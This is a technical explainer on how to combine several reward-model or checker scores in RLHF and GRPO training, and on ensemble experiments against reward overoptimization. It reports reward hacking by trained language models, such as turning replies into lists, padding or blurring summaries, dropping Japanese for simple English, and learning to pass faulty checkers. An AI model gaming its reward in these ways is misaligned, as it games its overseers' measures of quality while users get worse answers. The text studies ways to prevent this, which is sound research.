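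Shared errors remove most of the benefit, as with the count of bad candidates. Jessen and Mikosch show that if extreme values tend to occur together, the minimum can have the same tail exponent as a single score. Suppose one in a hundred extreme errors comes from a flaw that inflates all three scores equally. The minimum then exceeds 100 about once in a million responses instead of once in a trillion.

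### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Developers who find the mean too trusting and the minimum too strict can choose a rule in between. Hahami and colleagues derive one by imagining an adversary who puts weights on the K scores of an ensemble to make their weighted average as low as possible. The adversary pays a cost of β times the KL distance between the chosen weights and equal weights. The best choice for the adversary is to weight each score r in proportion to exp(−r/β), which puts more weight on lower scores. The weighted average plus the cost then comes to

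−β log mean exp(−r/β)

where the mean is over the K scores. When β is very large, unequal weights cost too much, and the formula gives the ordinary mean. When β is close to zero, unequal weights are almost free, and the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, m. The formula is then approximately m + β log K, which approaches m.

The variance penalty comes from large but finite values of β. Replacing exp(−r/β) with its approximation 1 − r/β + r²/(2β²), taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives roughly

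mean − variance / (2β)

This is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β), so the λ of 0.5 that Coste and colleagues favoured corresponds to β = 1. The variance penalty is exact if the uncertainty about a response's reward follows a normal distribution, but it is only approximate for a handful of separate scores, and the approximation is poor when β is small. The table uses the scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.7.

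| β | Weight on the lowest score | Full formula | Variance penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 35% | 0.696 | 0.696 |
| 1 | 48% | 0.658 | 0.660 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 0.409 | 0.300 |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 0.355 | −0.100 |

In the last row, the variance penalty gives a total well below the lowest of the three scores. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the scores could justify that total. They still recommend the variance penalty as a default for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the rest of the distribution's shape.

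Hahami and colleagues also propose using the KL penalty's β in this formula, which would leave developers one fewer setting to tune, but they acknowledge that the two coefficients play different roles and need not be equal. They choose a pessimistic formula because it guards against reward hacking, but probability theory doesn't require pessimism. Changing the signs in front of β and r to plus makes the formula reward disagreement among the models, and they derive that version from a Bayesian treatment of the same uncertainty.

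*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) uses the same formula to combine rewards for different goals, after standardizing each reward within the group of sampled responses. It also shows how the formula relates to a product. The mean of the scores r is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the values eʳ. So when β is very large, the formula ranks responses by a product on an unbounded scale, just as adding raw reward-model scores does. As β shrinks, the formula moves from that product to the minimum.

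No choice of β removes a shared error. If every model overrates a response by an amount c, each exp(−r/β) shrinks by the same factor, exp(−c/β), so the combined reward rises by exactly c.

### When a higher score lowers the total

Under a sum or a minimum, raising one score never lowers the total. The same is true of a product of positive scores, but it isn't true of the variance penalty. With K scores, and the variance defined as the average squared distance from the mean μ, the effect on the total of slightly raising one score r is

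(1/K) × (1 − 2λ(r − μ))

per point. This becomes negative once r exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ). Beyond that point, raising the score adds more to the penalty than to the mean. Hahami and colleagues define the variance by dividing by K − 1 instead of K, which lowers the turning point to (K − 1)/(2Kλ).

Suppose λ is 0.5, so the turning point is 1 above the mean, and four of five models give a response a score of 1. If the fifth model also gives it 1, the total is 1. As the fifth score rises, the total peaks at 1.125 when that score is 2.25, then falls to 0 when it is 6. The response then ranks below one that gets 0.5 from all five models, even though every model scores the first response higher. This breaks the first of Nash's conditions for a bargain, that no alternative may be better for everyone.

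The scale of the scores determines whether the turning point matters. With five scores between 0 and 1, no score can exceed the mean by more than 0.8, so the problem never arises at λ = 0.5. Raw scores vary much more. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* measured the variance of ten reward models' scores for the same response and found a median above 3.81 in every dataset, which corresponds to a standard deviation of almost 2. Scores more than 1 above the mean would then be common. Some of that spread may be meaningless because each model's zero is arbitrary, so developers need to align the zeros before penalizing variance.

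The turning point can be useful for an ensemble of models that estimate the same goal. If a response successfully exploited one model, that model's score would be far above the others, and lowering the total discourages this. The turning point makes little sense for different goals, because a response can lose reward for being exceptionally good at one of them. The full formula of Hahami and colleagues avoids this problem. Montero and colleagues show that the effect of raising a score equals the weight on that score, which is always positive. Raising an isolated high score adds almost nothing to the total, but never reduces it.

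## How the weakest and noisiest reward comes to steer training

Multiplying component rewards gives the lowest one the most weight. The logarithm of a product is log r₁ + … + log rₖ, and the derivative of log r is 1/r, so each component's weight is one over its score. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are about 1.1 and 10. A small improvement in the weak score raises the logarithm of the product nine times as much as the same improvement in the strong one. A sum gives both scores a weight of 1, and the minimum gives weight only to the lowest score.

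*Nash Gradient Aggregation as Risk Budgeting* (Zhao, 2026) describes the same effect in multi-task learning, where one model learns several tasks at once. One method chooses each training step to maximize the product of the tasks' gains, each raised to a chosen power b. A task that gains u has a weight of b/u, so the smaller its gain, the more it counts. This stops a task with a large gradient from dominating the step.

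GRPO and other policy-gradient methods never differentiate the reward, so 1/r does not appear in the calculation, but it still affects which responses score higher. Suppose GRPO samples two responses, one scoring (0.95, 0.08) and the other (0.85, 0.12). The first has the higher sum, 1.03 to 0.97, but the second has the higher product, 0.102 to 0.076. Training on the product therefore favours the second response, because its 0.04 lead on the weak reward outweighs its 0.10 deficit on the strong one.

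*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) shows that a small training step changes the average reward for an objective roughly in proportion to its covariance with the combined reward, measured over the model's own responses. An objective therefore improves when responses with a high combined reward also tend to do well on it, and gets worse when they tend to do badly. Under mild conditions, the result also holds for GRPO's usual clipped updates, which limit how much one step can change the model.

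For two independent rewards, the covariance of r₁ with the product r₁r₂ is the mean of r₂ times the variance of r₁. If the rewards average 0.9 and 0.1 and have equal variance, training on the product improves the weak one nine times as fast as the strong one. The product's partial derivatives at those averages give the same ratio.

Multiplying rewards can improve an objective that summing them would make worse. Suppose a hard objective averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, an easy one averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and their correlation is −0.5. The hard objective's covariance with the sum is 0.01 − 0.015 = −0.005, so it tends to fall as the sum rises. Its covariance with the product is about 0.8 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.015 = 0.005, so it tends to improve as the product rises.

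### Noise in the weakest score

The extra weight applies to errors as well as real improvements. Suppose the scores 0.9 and 0.1 each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. In the logarithm of the product, these standard deviations become about 0.05/0.9 = 0.056 and 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Squaring them gives variances of 0.003 and 0.25, so the weak component supplies about 99% of the variance, compared with half in the sum.

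Whether this does harm depends on which component the responses really differ on. Suppose the responses to a prompt really differ on only one of the two components, and those differences also have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the rewards are added, a third of the variation in the combined reward is real, whichever component differs. If they are multiplied, about half is real when the responses differ on the weak component, but only about 1% when they differ on the strong one. In the second case, training rewards responses almost entirely for errors that happen to raise their weak score.

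Taking the minimum can leave every component except the lowest with no effect on training. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) found a similar problem when training classifiers with Group-DRO, a method that concentrates on the group of examples with the worst results. The experiment used two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, with 20% of the labels in one of the large groups deliberately made wrong. The model could not fit the wrong labels, so that group's results stayed the worst and Group-DRO trained only on that group. A method that also accounted for how the groups affect one another had a lower worst-case error. Similarly, a component reward that stays low because it is noisy or impossible to satisfy could become the only one that affects training under a minimum.

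### The minimum of several noisy estimates

In an ensemble, every score estimates the same quantity, so the minimum is biased downwards even if each estimate is unbiased. The table assumes independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ.

| Estimate | Average error | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One score | 0 | σ |
| Mean of five | 0 | 0.45σ |
| Minimum of five | −1.16σ | 0.67σ |

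The minimum is less noisy than a single score but noisier than the mean. How much noisier depends on the distribution of the errors. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) gives formulas for errors spread evenly between −τ and τ. The minimum of N such estimates has an average error of −τ(N − 1)/(N + 1) and a variance of 4Nτ²/((N + 1)²(N + 2)). For five estimates, the average error is −0.67τ and the standard deviation is 0.28τ, only slightly above the mean's 0.26τ.

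Correlated errors make both the mean and the minimum noisier. Afrin and Shihab write the variance of the mean of K judges as σ²(1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K), where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6σ² instead of 0.2σ², about the same as averaging 1.7 independent judges. If the errors are normal, the variance of the minimum is about 0.72σ².

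If the downward bias is the same for every response, it has no effect on best-of-n or GRPO, which only compare responses. The bias matters when some responses have noisier scores than others. Suppose one response has a true quality of 0.70 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, while another has a true quality of 0.65 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The average minimum of five scores is 0.58 for the first and 0.63 for the second, so the worse response usually gets the higher reward. Penalizing disagreement between scores is useful if it comes from an exploited flaw, but this also penalizes good responses that are merely unusual.

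A downward bias can also cancel the upward bias that comes from picking the highest estimate. Lan and colleagues studied this in Q-learning, where an agent estimates each action's long-run value and prefers the action with the highest estimate. Suppose eight actions are equally good and the errors in the estimates are uniformly distributed between −τ and τ. By their formula, the highest estimate is too high by 0.78τ on average if each action has a single estimate, but too low by only 0.06τ if the agent uses the minimum of four estimates for each action.

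Lan and colleagues also tested when pessimism helps. An agent could take a guaranteed reward of 0 or move to a state with eight actions, each giving a random reward within 1 of a fixed average. When that average was −0.1, agents learned to avoid the state faster with methods that underestimate values. When it was +0.1, ordinary Q-learning, which overestimates them, learned fastest, and one strongly pessimistic method settled on the wrong choice.

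### False passes and false failures

When several pass-or-fail checks test the same property, taking their product or minimum requires a response to pass all of them, which makes false passes rarer and false failures more common. Suppose each check passes 10% of wrong responses and fails 10% of correct ones, and the checks err independently.

| Rule | False passes | False failures | 1 minus both rates |
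| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check | 10% | 10% | 0.80 |
| All of three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 0.73 |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.94 |

The last column matters because *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under GRPO, the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. Here J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, and σ is the standard deviation of the pass-or-fail reward. Training makes correct responses more common if J is positive and rarer if J is negative, and has no consistent effect if J is zero. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) derives the same factor. By this measure, requiring all three checks is worse than using one check alone, and a majority vote is best.

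But σ depends on how many responses pass, which changes the comparison. The table gives J/σ for different shares of correct responses.

| Correct responses | One check | All of three | Majority | Perfect check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.31 | 3.84 | 3.58 | 4.59 |
| 50% | 1.60 | 1.51 | 1.89 | 2.00 |
| 95% | 2.31 | 1.58 | 3.58 | 4.59 |

On a hard problem, where 5% of responses are correct, requiring all three checks to pass gives a stronger signal than a single check or a majority vote. Most responses are wrong, so false passes are common, and only 32% of the responses that pass a single check are correct. The share is 65% under a majority vote and 97% when all three checks must pass. On an easy problem, false failures weaken the signal more than false passes do, and requiring all three checks to pass gives the weakest signal.

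*Rate or Fate?* concludes that errors change how fast a model learns but not its final accuracy, as long as J is positive. With a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. But El Mansouri and colleagues prove that errors also lower final accuracy when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that the two results are compatible because *Rate or Fate?* assumes no such penalty.

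Gupta and Joshi also note that false passes do more harm than false failures at the same J. In one coding experiment by Rad and colleagues, the model trained at a J of 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false failures and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 without errors. J therefore somewhat understates the value of requiring every check to pass.

All of this assumes random errors, which a model cannot learn to cause. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested checkers that consistently accepted certain wrong answers. Training drove the rate of false passes close to 100%. A checker that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct value had fewer false passes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results.

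Requiring a response to pass every check helps most against errors of this kind. Suppose a model learns to make every wrong response pass one of the three checks, while correct responses still fail each check 10% of the time. J falls to −0.10 if that check is used alone, but it stays at 0.78 under a majority vote and 0.72 when a response must pass all three. If the model can fool two of the checks, J is −0.03 under a majority vote and 0.63 when a response must pass all three.

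These figures assume that the checks err independently. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. If the three checks always err on the same responses, all three rules have the same 10% error rates as one check.

A majority vote also works only when all the checks test the same property. If they test different requirements, it could accept a program that is fast and readable but gives wrong answers. Requiring a response to pass every check avoids this, but false failures add up. If each of ten checks independently fails 10% of the responses that meet its requirement, a response that meets all ten will still fail at least one check about 65% of the time.

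### Scores without a fixed zero

The scores of a reward model trained on preferences include an arbitrary constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the minimum of an ensemble's scores is meaningless if its members have different constants.

Suppose one model gives responses A and B scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them 1.5 and 3. The minimum is 1.5 for A and 1 for B, so A wins. If the first model had happened to learn scores 5 points higher, 7 and 6, the minimum would be 1.5 for A and 3 for B, so B would win even though neither model's preferences had changed. The sum prefers B in both cases, and *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that adding a constant to every reward in a group has no effect on GRPO's advantages.

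Converting the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 before multiplying them doesn't solve the problem. With the S-shaped function σ(x), a raw score x has weight 1 − σ(x) in the logarithm of the product, which is 0.95 at x = −3 and 0.05 at x = 3. If two models had identical preferences but their constants happened to put their scores near −3 and 3, the lower-scoring model would count about 20 times as much.

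Rescaling each model's scores by its overall mean and standard deviation isn't enough either. Afrin and Shihab note that this leaves differences between prompts in place. Eisenstein and colleagues instead add a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Subtracting each model's average over the responses sampled for a prompt also removes the constant, but it makes some scores negative, which makes them unsuitable for a product. A good response can then get a low score because others in its group are better. Models trained to rate individual responses, for example for factual accuracy, don't have this problem, because their training data fix the zero point.

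### Groups in which every product is zero

If every response in a GRPO group gets the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and the advantage is undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Multiplying rewards makes it more common for every response in a group to get the same reward. Suppose a response has to pass three independent checks and has a 20% chance of passing each. It passes all three 0.8% of the time, so in 94% of groups of eight, every response gets a product of zero. If the reward is instead the number of checks passed, all eight responses get the same reward in about 0.5% of groups. Some training runs that rewarded only responses passing every check have stalled for this reason.

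When only one response in a group of eight gets a 1, its advantage is about 2.65 and the others' is −0.38. A false pass gets the same large advantage as a real one. On hard problems, the all-pass rule therefore prevents many false passes but also leaves fewer groups to learn from. In the earlier example, where 5% of responses are correct, 74% of groups of eight have no passing response when all three checks are required, compared with 30% for a single check and 66% for a perfect one.

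Products close to zero cause a different problem, because dividing by the standard deviation gives rewards of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 the same advantages as rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If one component scores near zero on every response, small errors in that score can still produce a full-sized update. Setting a floor, such as raising all scores below 0.05 to 0.05, helps because the other components decide the ranking when every response's weak score is below the floor. But training then doesn't encourage improvements in the weak component until its score rises above the floor.

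### Sums follow the reward that varies most

Adding rewards doesn't give them equal influence either. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2025) proves that when rewards are uncorrelated and groups are large, each reward's correlation with GRPO's advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. Their correlations with the advantage are then about 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little influence on training.

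The researchers saw the effect when they trained small language models to translate English into Japanese. The reward was the sum of BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation accuracy, and jReadability, which scores how easy Japanese text is to read. jReadability varied more between responses than BLEURT did. They also tested translation into Chinese, with a different measure of readability. Their alternative, MO-GRPO, standardizes each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B. Its third row shows how often GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, preferred the trained model's Japanese translation to the starting model's.

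| Measure | Starting model | GRPO | MO-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (BLEURT), Japanese | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Readability, Japanese | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Preferred by the judge, Japanese | 50% | 35.6% | 68.8% |
| Outputs not in Chinese, Chinese task | 14.7% | 68.7% | 5.6% |

The model trained with GRPO first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese, answering in simple English that scored 0.99 for readability. GRPO did less damage to two other starting models, Sarashina and Qwen. The judge preferred the GRPO-trained model's Japanese translations to the starting model's in 66.0% of cases for Sarashina and 53.0% for Qwen, but MO-GRPO did better, at 76.8% and 88.8%.

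A simpler test used no language model. An agent chose among 50 options and received three rewards for each choice, with noise standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. The noisiest reward can therefore also dominate training when rewards are added, if its noise is large enough.

With a sum, developers can often correct this by rescaling the rewards. Ichihara and colleagues found that fixing each reward's scale before training also prevented reward hacking in the Japanese task, though performance was slightly lower than with MO-GRPO. It also helped to repair the faulty reward by adding a large penalty for answers in the wrong language. GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs then fell to 1.2%, and the judge preferred GRPO's translations in 71.5% of cases, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

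Multiplying the rewards would probably have helped little at first. A reward's share of the variation in a product is roughly proportional to its variance divided by the square of its average. BLEURT and jReadability started with nearly the same average, 0.65 and 0.67, so the product would have followed jReadability almost as closely as the sum did. By the end of GRPO's training, the averages were 0.60 and 0.90, so a small gain in BLEURT would have raised the product 1.5 times as much as the same gain in jReadability.

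Standardizing each reward separately also preserves information that is lost when the rewards are summed first. *GDPO* (2026) gives an example with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response passes neither check, GRPO on the sum gives the other response the same advantage whether it passes one check or both. Standardizing each reward first gives it twice the advantage for passing both as for passing one.

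Standardizing rewards can amplify noise, just as multiplying them does. If all the responses in a group are equally honest, an honesty reward with random errors of 0.01 gets as much influence as an accuracy reward with real differences of 0.3. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when some reward models are less reliable, and suggest weighting each reward by the developer's confidence in it. They tested language models with only two rewards at a time and used automatic judges instead of people.

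## Experiments with several estimates of one goal

Taking the minimum of an ensemble's estimates should filter out errors that only some members make. But the minimum is noisier than the mean, and it doesn't remove errors that all members share. Since 2023, several groups have measured the net effect when an ensemble scores a language model's responses.

### Five reward models with different seeds

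Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimization in language models. They followed the gold-model method of Gao and colleagues, using open models and data. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, and the language model they optimized had 1.4 billion parameters. The proxy reward models had 44 million parameters in the main experiments and 7 million or 1.3 billion in others.

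The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. In many of the experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of these labels because human annotators disagree at about that rate. All five members of an ensemble learned from the same labels, including the reversed ones, and differed only in the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

Even so, the five models led to different results when the researchers optimized against each one alone. The model with the highest error on held-out data did not lead to overoptimization, while others did, so a developer could not have found the safe model by checking accuracy on that data.

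In best-of-n, with n up to 12,500 (a KL distance of about 8.4), all three combination rules beat a single reward model. Their final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the single-model average with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Using the mean still led to overoptimization when a quarter of the labels were wrong, with the gold score peaking and then falling as n grew. The gold score did not fall under the minimum or the variance penalty.

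These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale, so win rates are easier to interpret. The table shows how often responses obtained with the whole ensemble scored higher under the gold model than responses obtained with one member alone, when 25% of the labels were wrong.

| Optimization and reward model size | Mean | Variance penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
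| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The minimum scored 58.3% in the second row and 57.9% in the fourth. In best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter models, the three rules were within about half a point of one another, which is less than the variation between ensemble members. Most of the gain there came from using an ensemble, whatever the rule. The rule mattered much more in reinforcement learning, where averaging the smallest models was hardly better than using a single one.

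For reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which changes the model in many small steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. A KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold score. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a KL penalty of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably. With noisy labels, the mean gave its best final score at a KL penalty of 0.1. The minimum and the variance penalty thus let the model move further from its starting point before the reward became misleading. In a longer run of 10,000 steps with a KL penalty of 0.01, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best level.

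Disagreement within the ensemble suggests why. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when PPO maximized their mean, but only to about 1.2 times with the variance penalty. Training on the mean moved the language model towards responses that some members rated much higher than others, as would be expected if it were exploiting individual members.

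Going from three members to four noticeably improved results, but a fifth usually added little. The variance penalty needed hardly any tuning, since most reasonable values of λ worked well.

### Human preferences and twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google published a study with less encouraging results two months later. They used human preference data for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. For a third task, summarizing news articles without contradicting them, the reward came from models trained to predict whether one text follows from another.

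Their main innovation was to vary the pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. They pretrained five models with different seeds at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They combined these into two kinds of five-member ensembles. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble shared their pretraining, like those of Coste and colleagues, while each member of a pretraining ensemble came from a different pretraining run.

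The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary held-out data. For summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they often disagreed, choosing the same one 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% if they did not.

An average summary scored 0.67. The summary that a reward model picked out of 64 scored 2.88 from that model, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent gain over an average summary therefore disappeared when a differently pretrained model did the scoring, but only about a tenth disappeared when the scorer had the same pretraining. Members of a fine-tuning ensemble share many errors inherited from pretraining.

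Eisenstein and colleagues measured quality with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. The win rate is the share of prompts on which this model scored the optimized response higher than one from the starting model. When the largest reward models used for selection picked the best of 64 summaries, the win rate was 90.0% with the mean of a pretraining ensemble, 87.3% with the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% with a single reward model.

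The paper also tested the minimum, judged it inferior overall, and left it out of most of its results. The appendix gives best-of-n win rates for every rule. The table shows a selection of these, for the best of 64 summaries and the best of 32 assistant replies. The penalty here subtracts one standard deviation instead of the variance.

| Task, size and ensemble | Mean | Mean minus deviation | Median | Minimum | Single model |
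| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, 220M, pretraining | 72.1% | 73.1% | 71.5% | 72.7% | 68.5% |
| Summaries, 770M, pretraining | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 84.1% | 79.2% |
| Summaries, 3B, pretraining | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 85.3% |
| Summaries, 3B, fine-tuning | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 86.8% | 85.3% |
| Replies, 220M, pretraining | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.9% | 74.1% | 72.7% |
| Replies, 770M, pretraining | 79.2% | 77.9% | 78.4% | 77.6% | 75.9% |
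| Replies, 3B, pretraining | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.8% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Replies, 3B, fine-tuning | 80.5% | 78.8% | 79.0% | 78.8% | 77.9% |

The minimum beat a single model in every row, but it beat the mean in only one, for summaries with the smallest reward models. The researchers suggest that the scores' high variance was a bigger problem there. The gaps are small, at most 2.4 points. For summaries, having more diverse members mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. Even the minimum of a pretraining ensemble, at 88.3%, did better than the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble, at 87.3%. For replies, the mean of the less diverse fine-tuning ensemble did better than the minimum of the pretraining ensemble.

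Reinforcement learning moved the language models much further from their starting point than best-of-n did. The next table gives the larger reward model's average score for assistant replies after training against the smallest reward models. A lower KL penalty means stronger optimization.

| Reward used in training | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
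| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean minus deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

The score eventually falls in every row. With a single model, the decline had begun by a penalty of 0.05, and with the ensembles it began later. Subtracting the deviation slightly improved the fine-tuning ensemble's score under strong optimization but halved the pretraining ensemble's final score. With the largest reward models and a pretraining ensemble, the score was still rising at the lowest penalty tested, 0.01.

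The larger reward model was trained on the same preferences as the ensemble, so it could make the same mistakes. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those preferences, to compare responses. Its comparisons also favored ensembles over single models, but they showed more reward hacking than the larger reward model's scores did, with win rates falling as training moved the model further from its starting point.

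### Exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the trained models had learned to write, and found five exploits that the ensembles had not prevented:

- Assistant replies turned into lists. About 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them. After training, the share was roughly 50%.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
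- These summaries also copied more. The longest sequence of characters that they shared with the post doubled.
- News summaries became much shorter when training rewarded factual consistency.
- News summaries also left out numbers, since a vague summary is less likely to contradict the article.

Some of these habits exaggerated a weak pattern in the data. For example, annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries, but the ones they preferred were much shorter than those the model wrote after training. The researchers' explanation is that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but poorly for responses far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate the same pattern in the same wrong direction.

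All of these results came from pretraining ensembles combined by the mean, and the paper does not repeat the analysis with the minimum. The minimum would have stopped an exploit only if at least one member gave it a low enough score. Suppose five reward models each give a plain reply a score of 1, and they give a list 2, 2, 2, 1.2 and 0.8. The mean rises to 1.6, so training on the mean encourages lists, but the minimum falls to 0.8. If the list had scored 2, 2, 2, 1.5 and 1.3, the minimum would also have risen, to 1.3.

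Lists are the most promising case for taking the minimum. When the researchers trained a language model against each of the five reward models separately, the share of outputs that were lists reached about 50% for only three. The other two may have rewarded lists less, in which case the minimum would have weakened or removed the incentive to write them. This is uncertain, because a reward model can give higher scores to lists even if training against it happens to raise the score in another way.

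The minimum would probably have done less to prevent the other exploits, because training on any single member produced them. Summaries of Reddit posts grew much longer, and news summaries became shorter and vaguer. The minimum could still have limited the damage, because with a KL penalty, a smaller gain in reward justifies less movement away from the starting model. Stopping such an exploit altogether would require a reward that measures something else, such as whether a summary covers the article's main points.

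### Why the two studies disagree

Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative rules practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, and that the minimum is usually worse than the mean. The studies differed in at least four ways that could explain their different conclusions.

The source of the labels probably matters most for shared errors. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, and five models do not learn a common preference for lists or long answers from random mistakes. Human preferences have consistent tendencies, which every model learns. The gold-model setup also counts the gold model's own tendencies as correct.

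Diversity among ensemble members does not explain the first study's better results, since its ensembles were of the less diverse kind. A lack of diversity has also been suggested as a reason for the minimum's poor results in the second study. Hahami and colleagues argue that the minimum does worse than the mean when an ensemble is small or its members' errors are correlated, because it uses only the lowest score. The appendix figures do not fit the claim about correlation very well. With the two larger sizes of reward model, the minimum trailed the mean by more in the diverse ensembles than in the less diverse ones, on both tasks. For summaries with the largest models, the gap was 1.7 points in the diverse ensembles and 0.5 in the less diverse ones. If members agree closely, all the rules give nearly the same result, so choosing the minimum loses little. The extra noise in a minimum of several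 independent estimates seems a better explanation.

The quality of the reward models probably also mattered. In the first study, most of the reward models had 44 million parameters, and many were trained on data with a quarter of the labels wrong. The minimum is good at removing large individual errors. The second study used models at least five times as large, and the minimum beat the mean only with the smallest of them.

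The two studies also differed in how strongly they optimized. Eisenstein and colleagues chose the best of 64 summaries, which corresponds to a KL distance of about 3.2, against 8.4 for the best of 12,500 in the study by Coste and colleagues. In the latter study, the mean declined only late in the search, well past the point where Eisenstein and colleagues stopped their best-of-n experiments. In reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained for longer, with 20,000 steps at each penalty, while Coste and colleagues usually trained for 3,000. Longer training gives a model more time to find exploits, but Eisenstein and colleagues published no reinforcement learning results for the minimum. The two studies therefore tested the minimum under strong optimization only with a gold model's labels, and tested it with human preferences only under weak optimization.

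### Cheaper ensembles and a partial minimum

Running five reward models takes five times the computation of running one. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reduced this computation in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* by sharing almost the whole network. Their reward model had a single body and three small output layers, or heads. Each head produced its own score, and training used the lowest of the three.

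They compared the three heads, combined by the minimum, with a full ensemble of three separate models combined the same way, and with a single reward model. The language model and the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model 6.7 billion. With the single model, the gold score rose and then fell. The three heads avoided most of that decline and did about as well as the full ensemble, with one pass through the training data instead of three.

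It is surprising that three heads on one body were diverse enough to help, given how much pretraining mattered in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that the experiment again used a gold model, so errors the heads shared with the gold model did not show up. The researchers did not train a language model on the mean of the three heads, so the result is stronger evidence for using an ensemble than for taking the minimum.

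Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, tested a compromise on a larger language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their reward model also had several heads on one body, but each of its five heads learned from a different fifth of the data. Each head produced a score and an estimate of its uncertainty. Training maximized a weighted average of the minimum score and the score of the most confident head, which they called the nominal reward.

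They judged the trained models by 16 standard benchmarks instead of a gold reward. The table shows the models' average published accuracy on 15 of these, leaving out a test of emotional understanding that uses a different scale.

| Reward used in training | After 200 steps | After 800 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| Nominal reward only | 62.8% | 63.0% |
| 60% nominal, 40% minimum | 63.6% | 63.9% |
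| 40% nominal, 60% minimum | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Minimum only | 63.1% | 64.0% |

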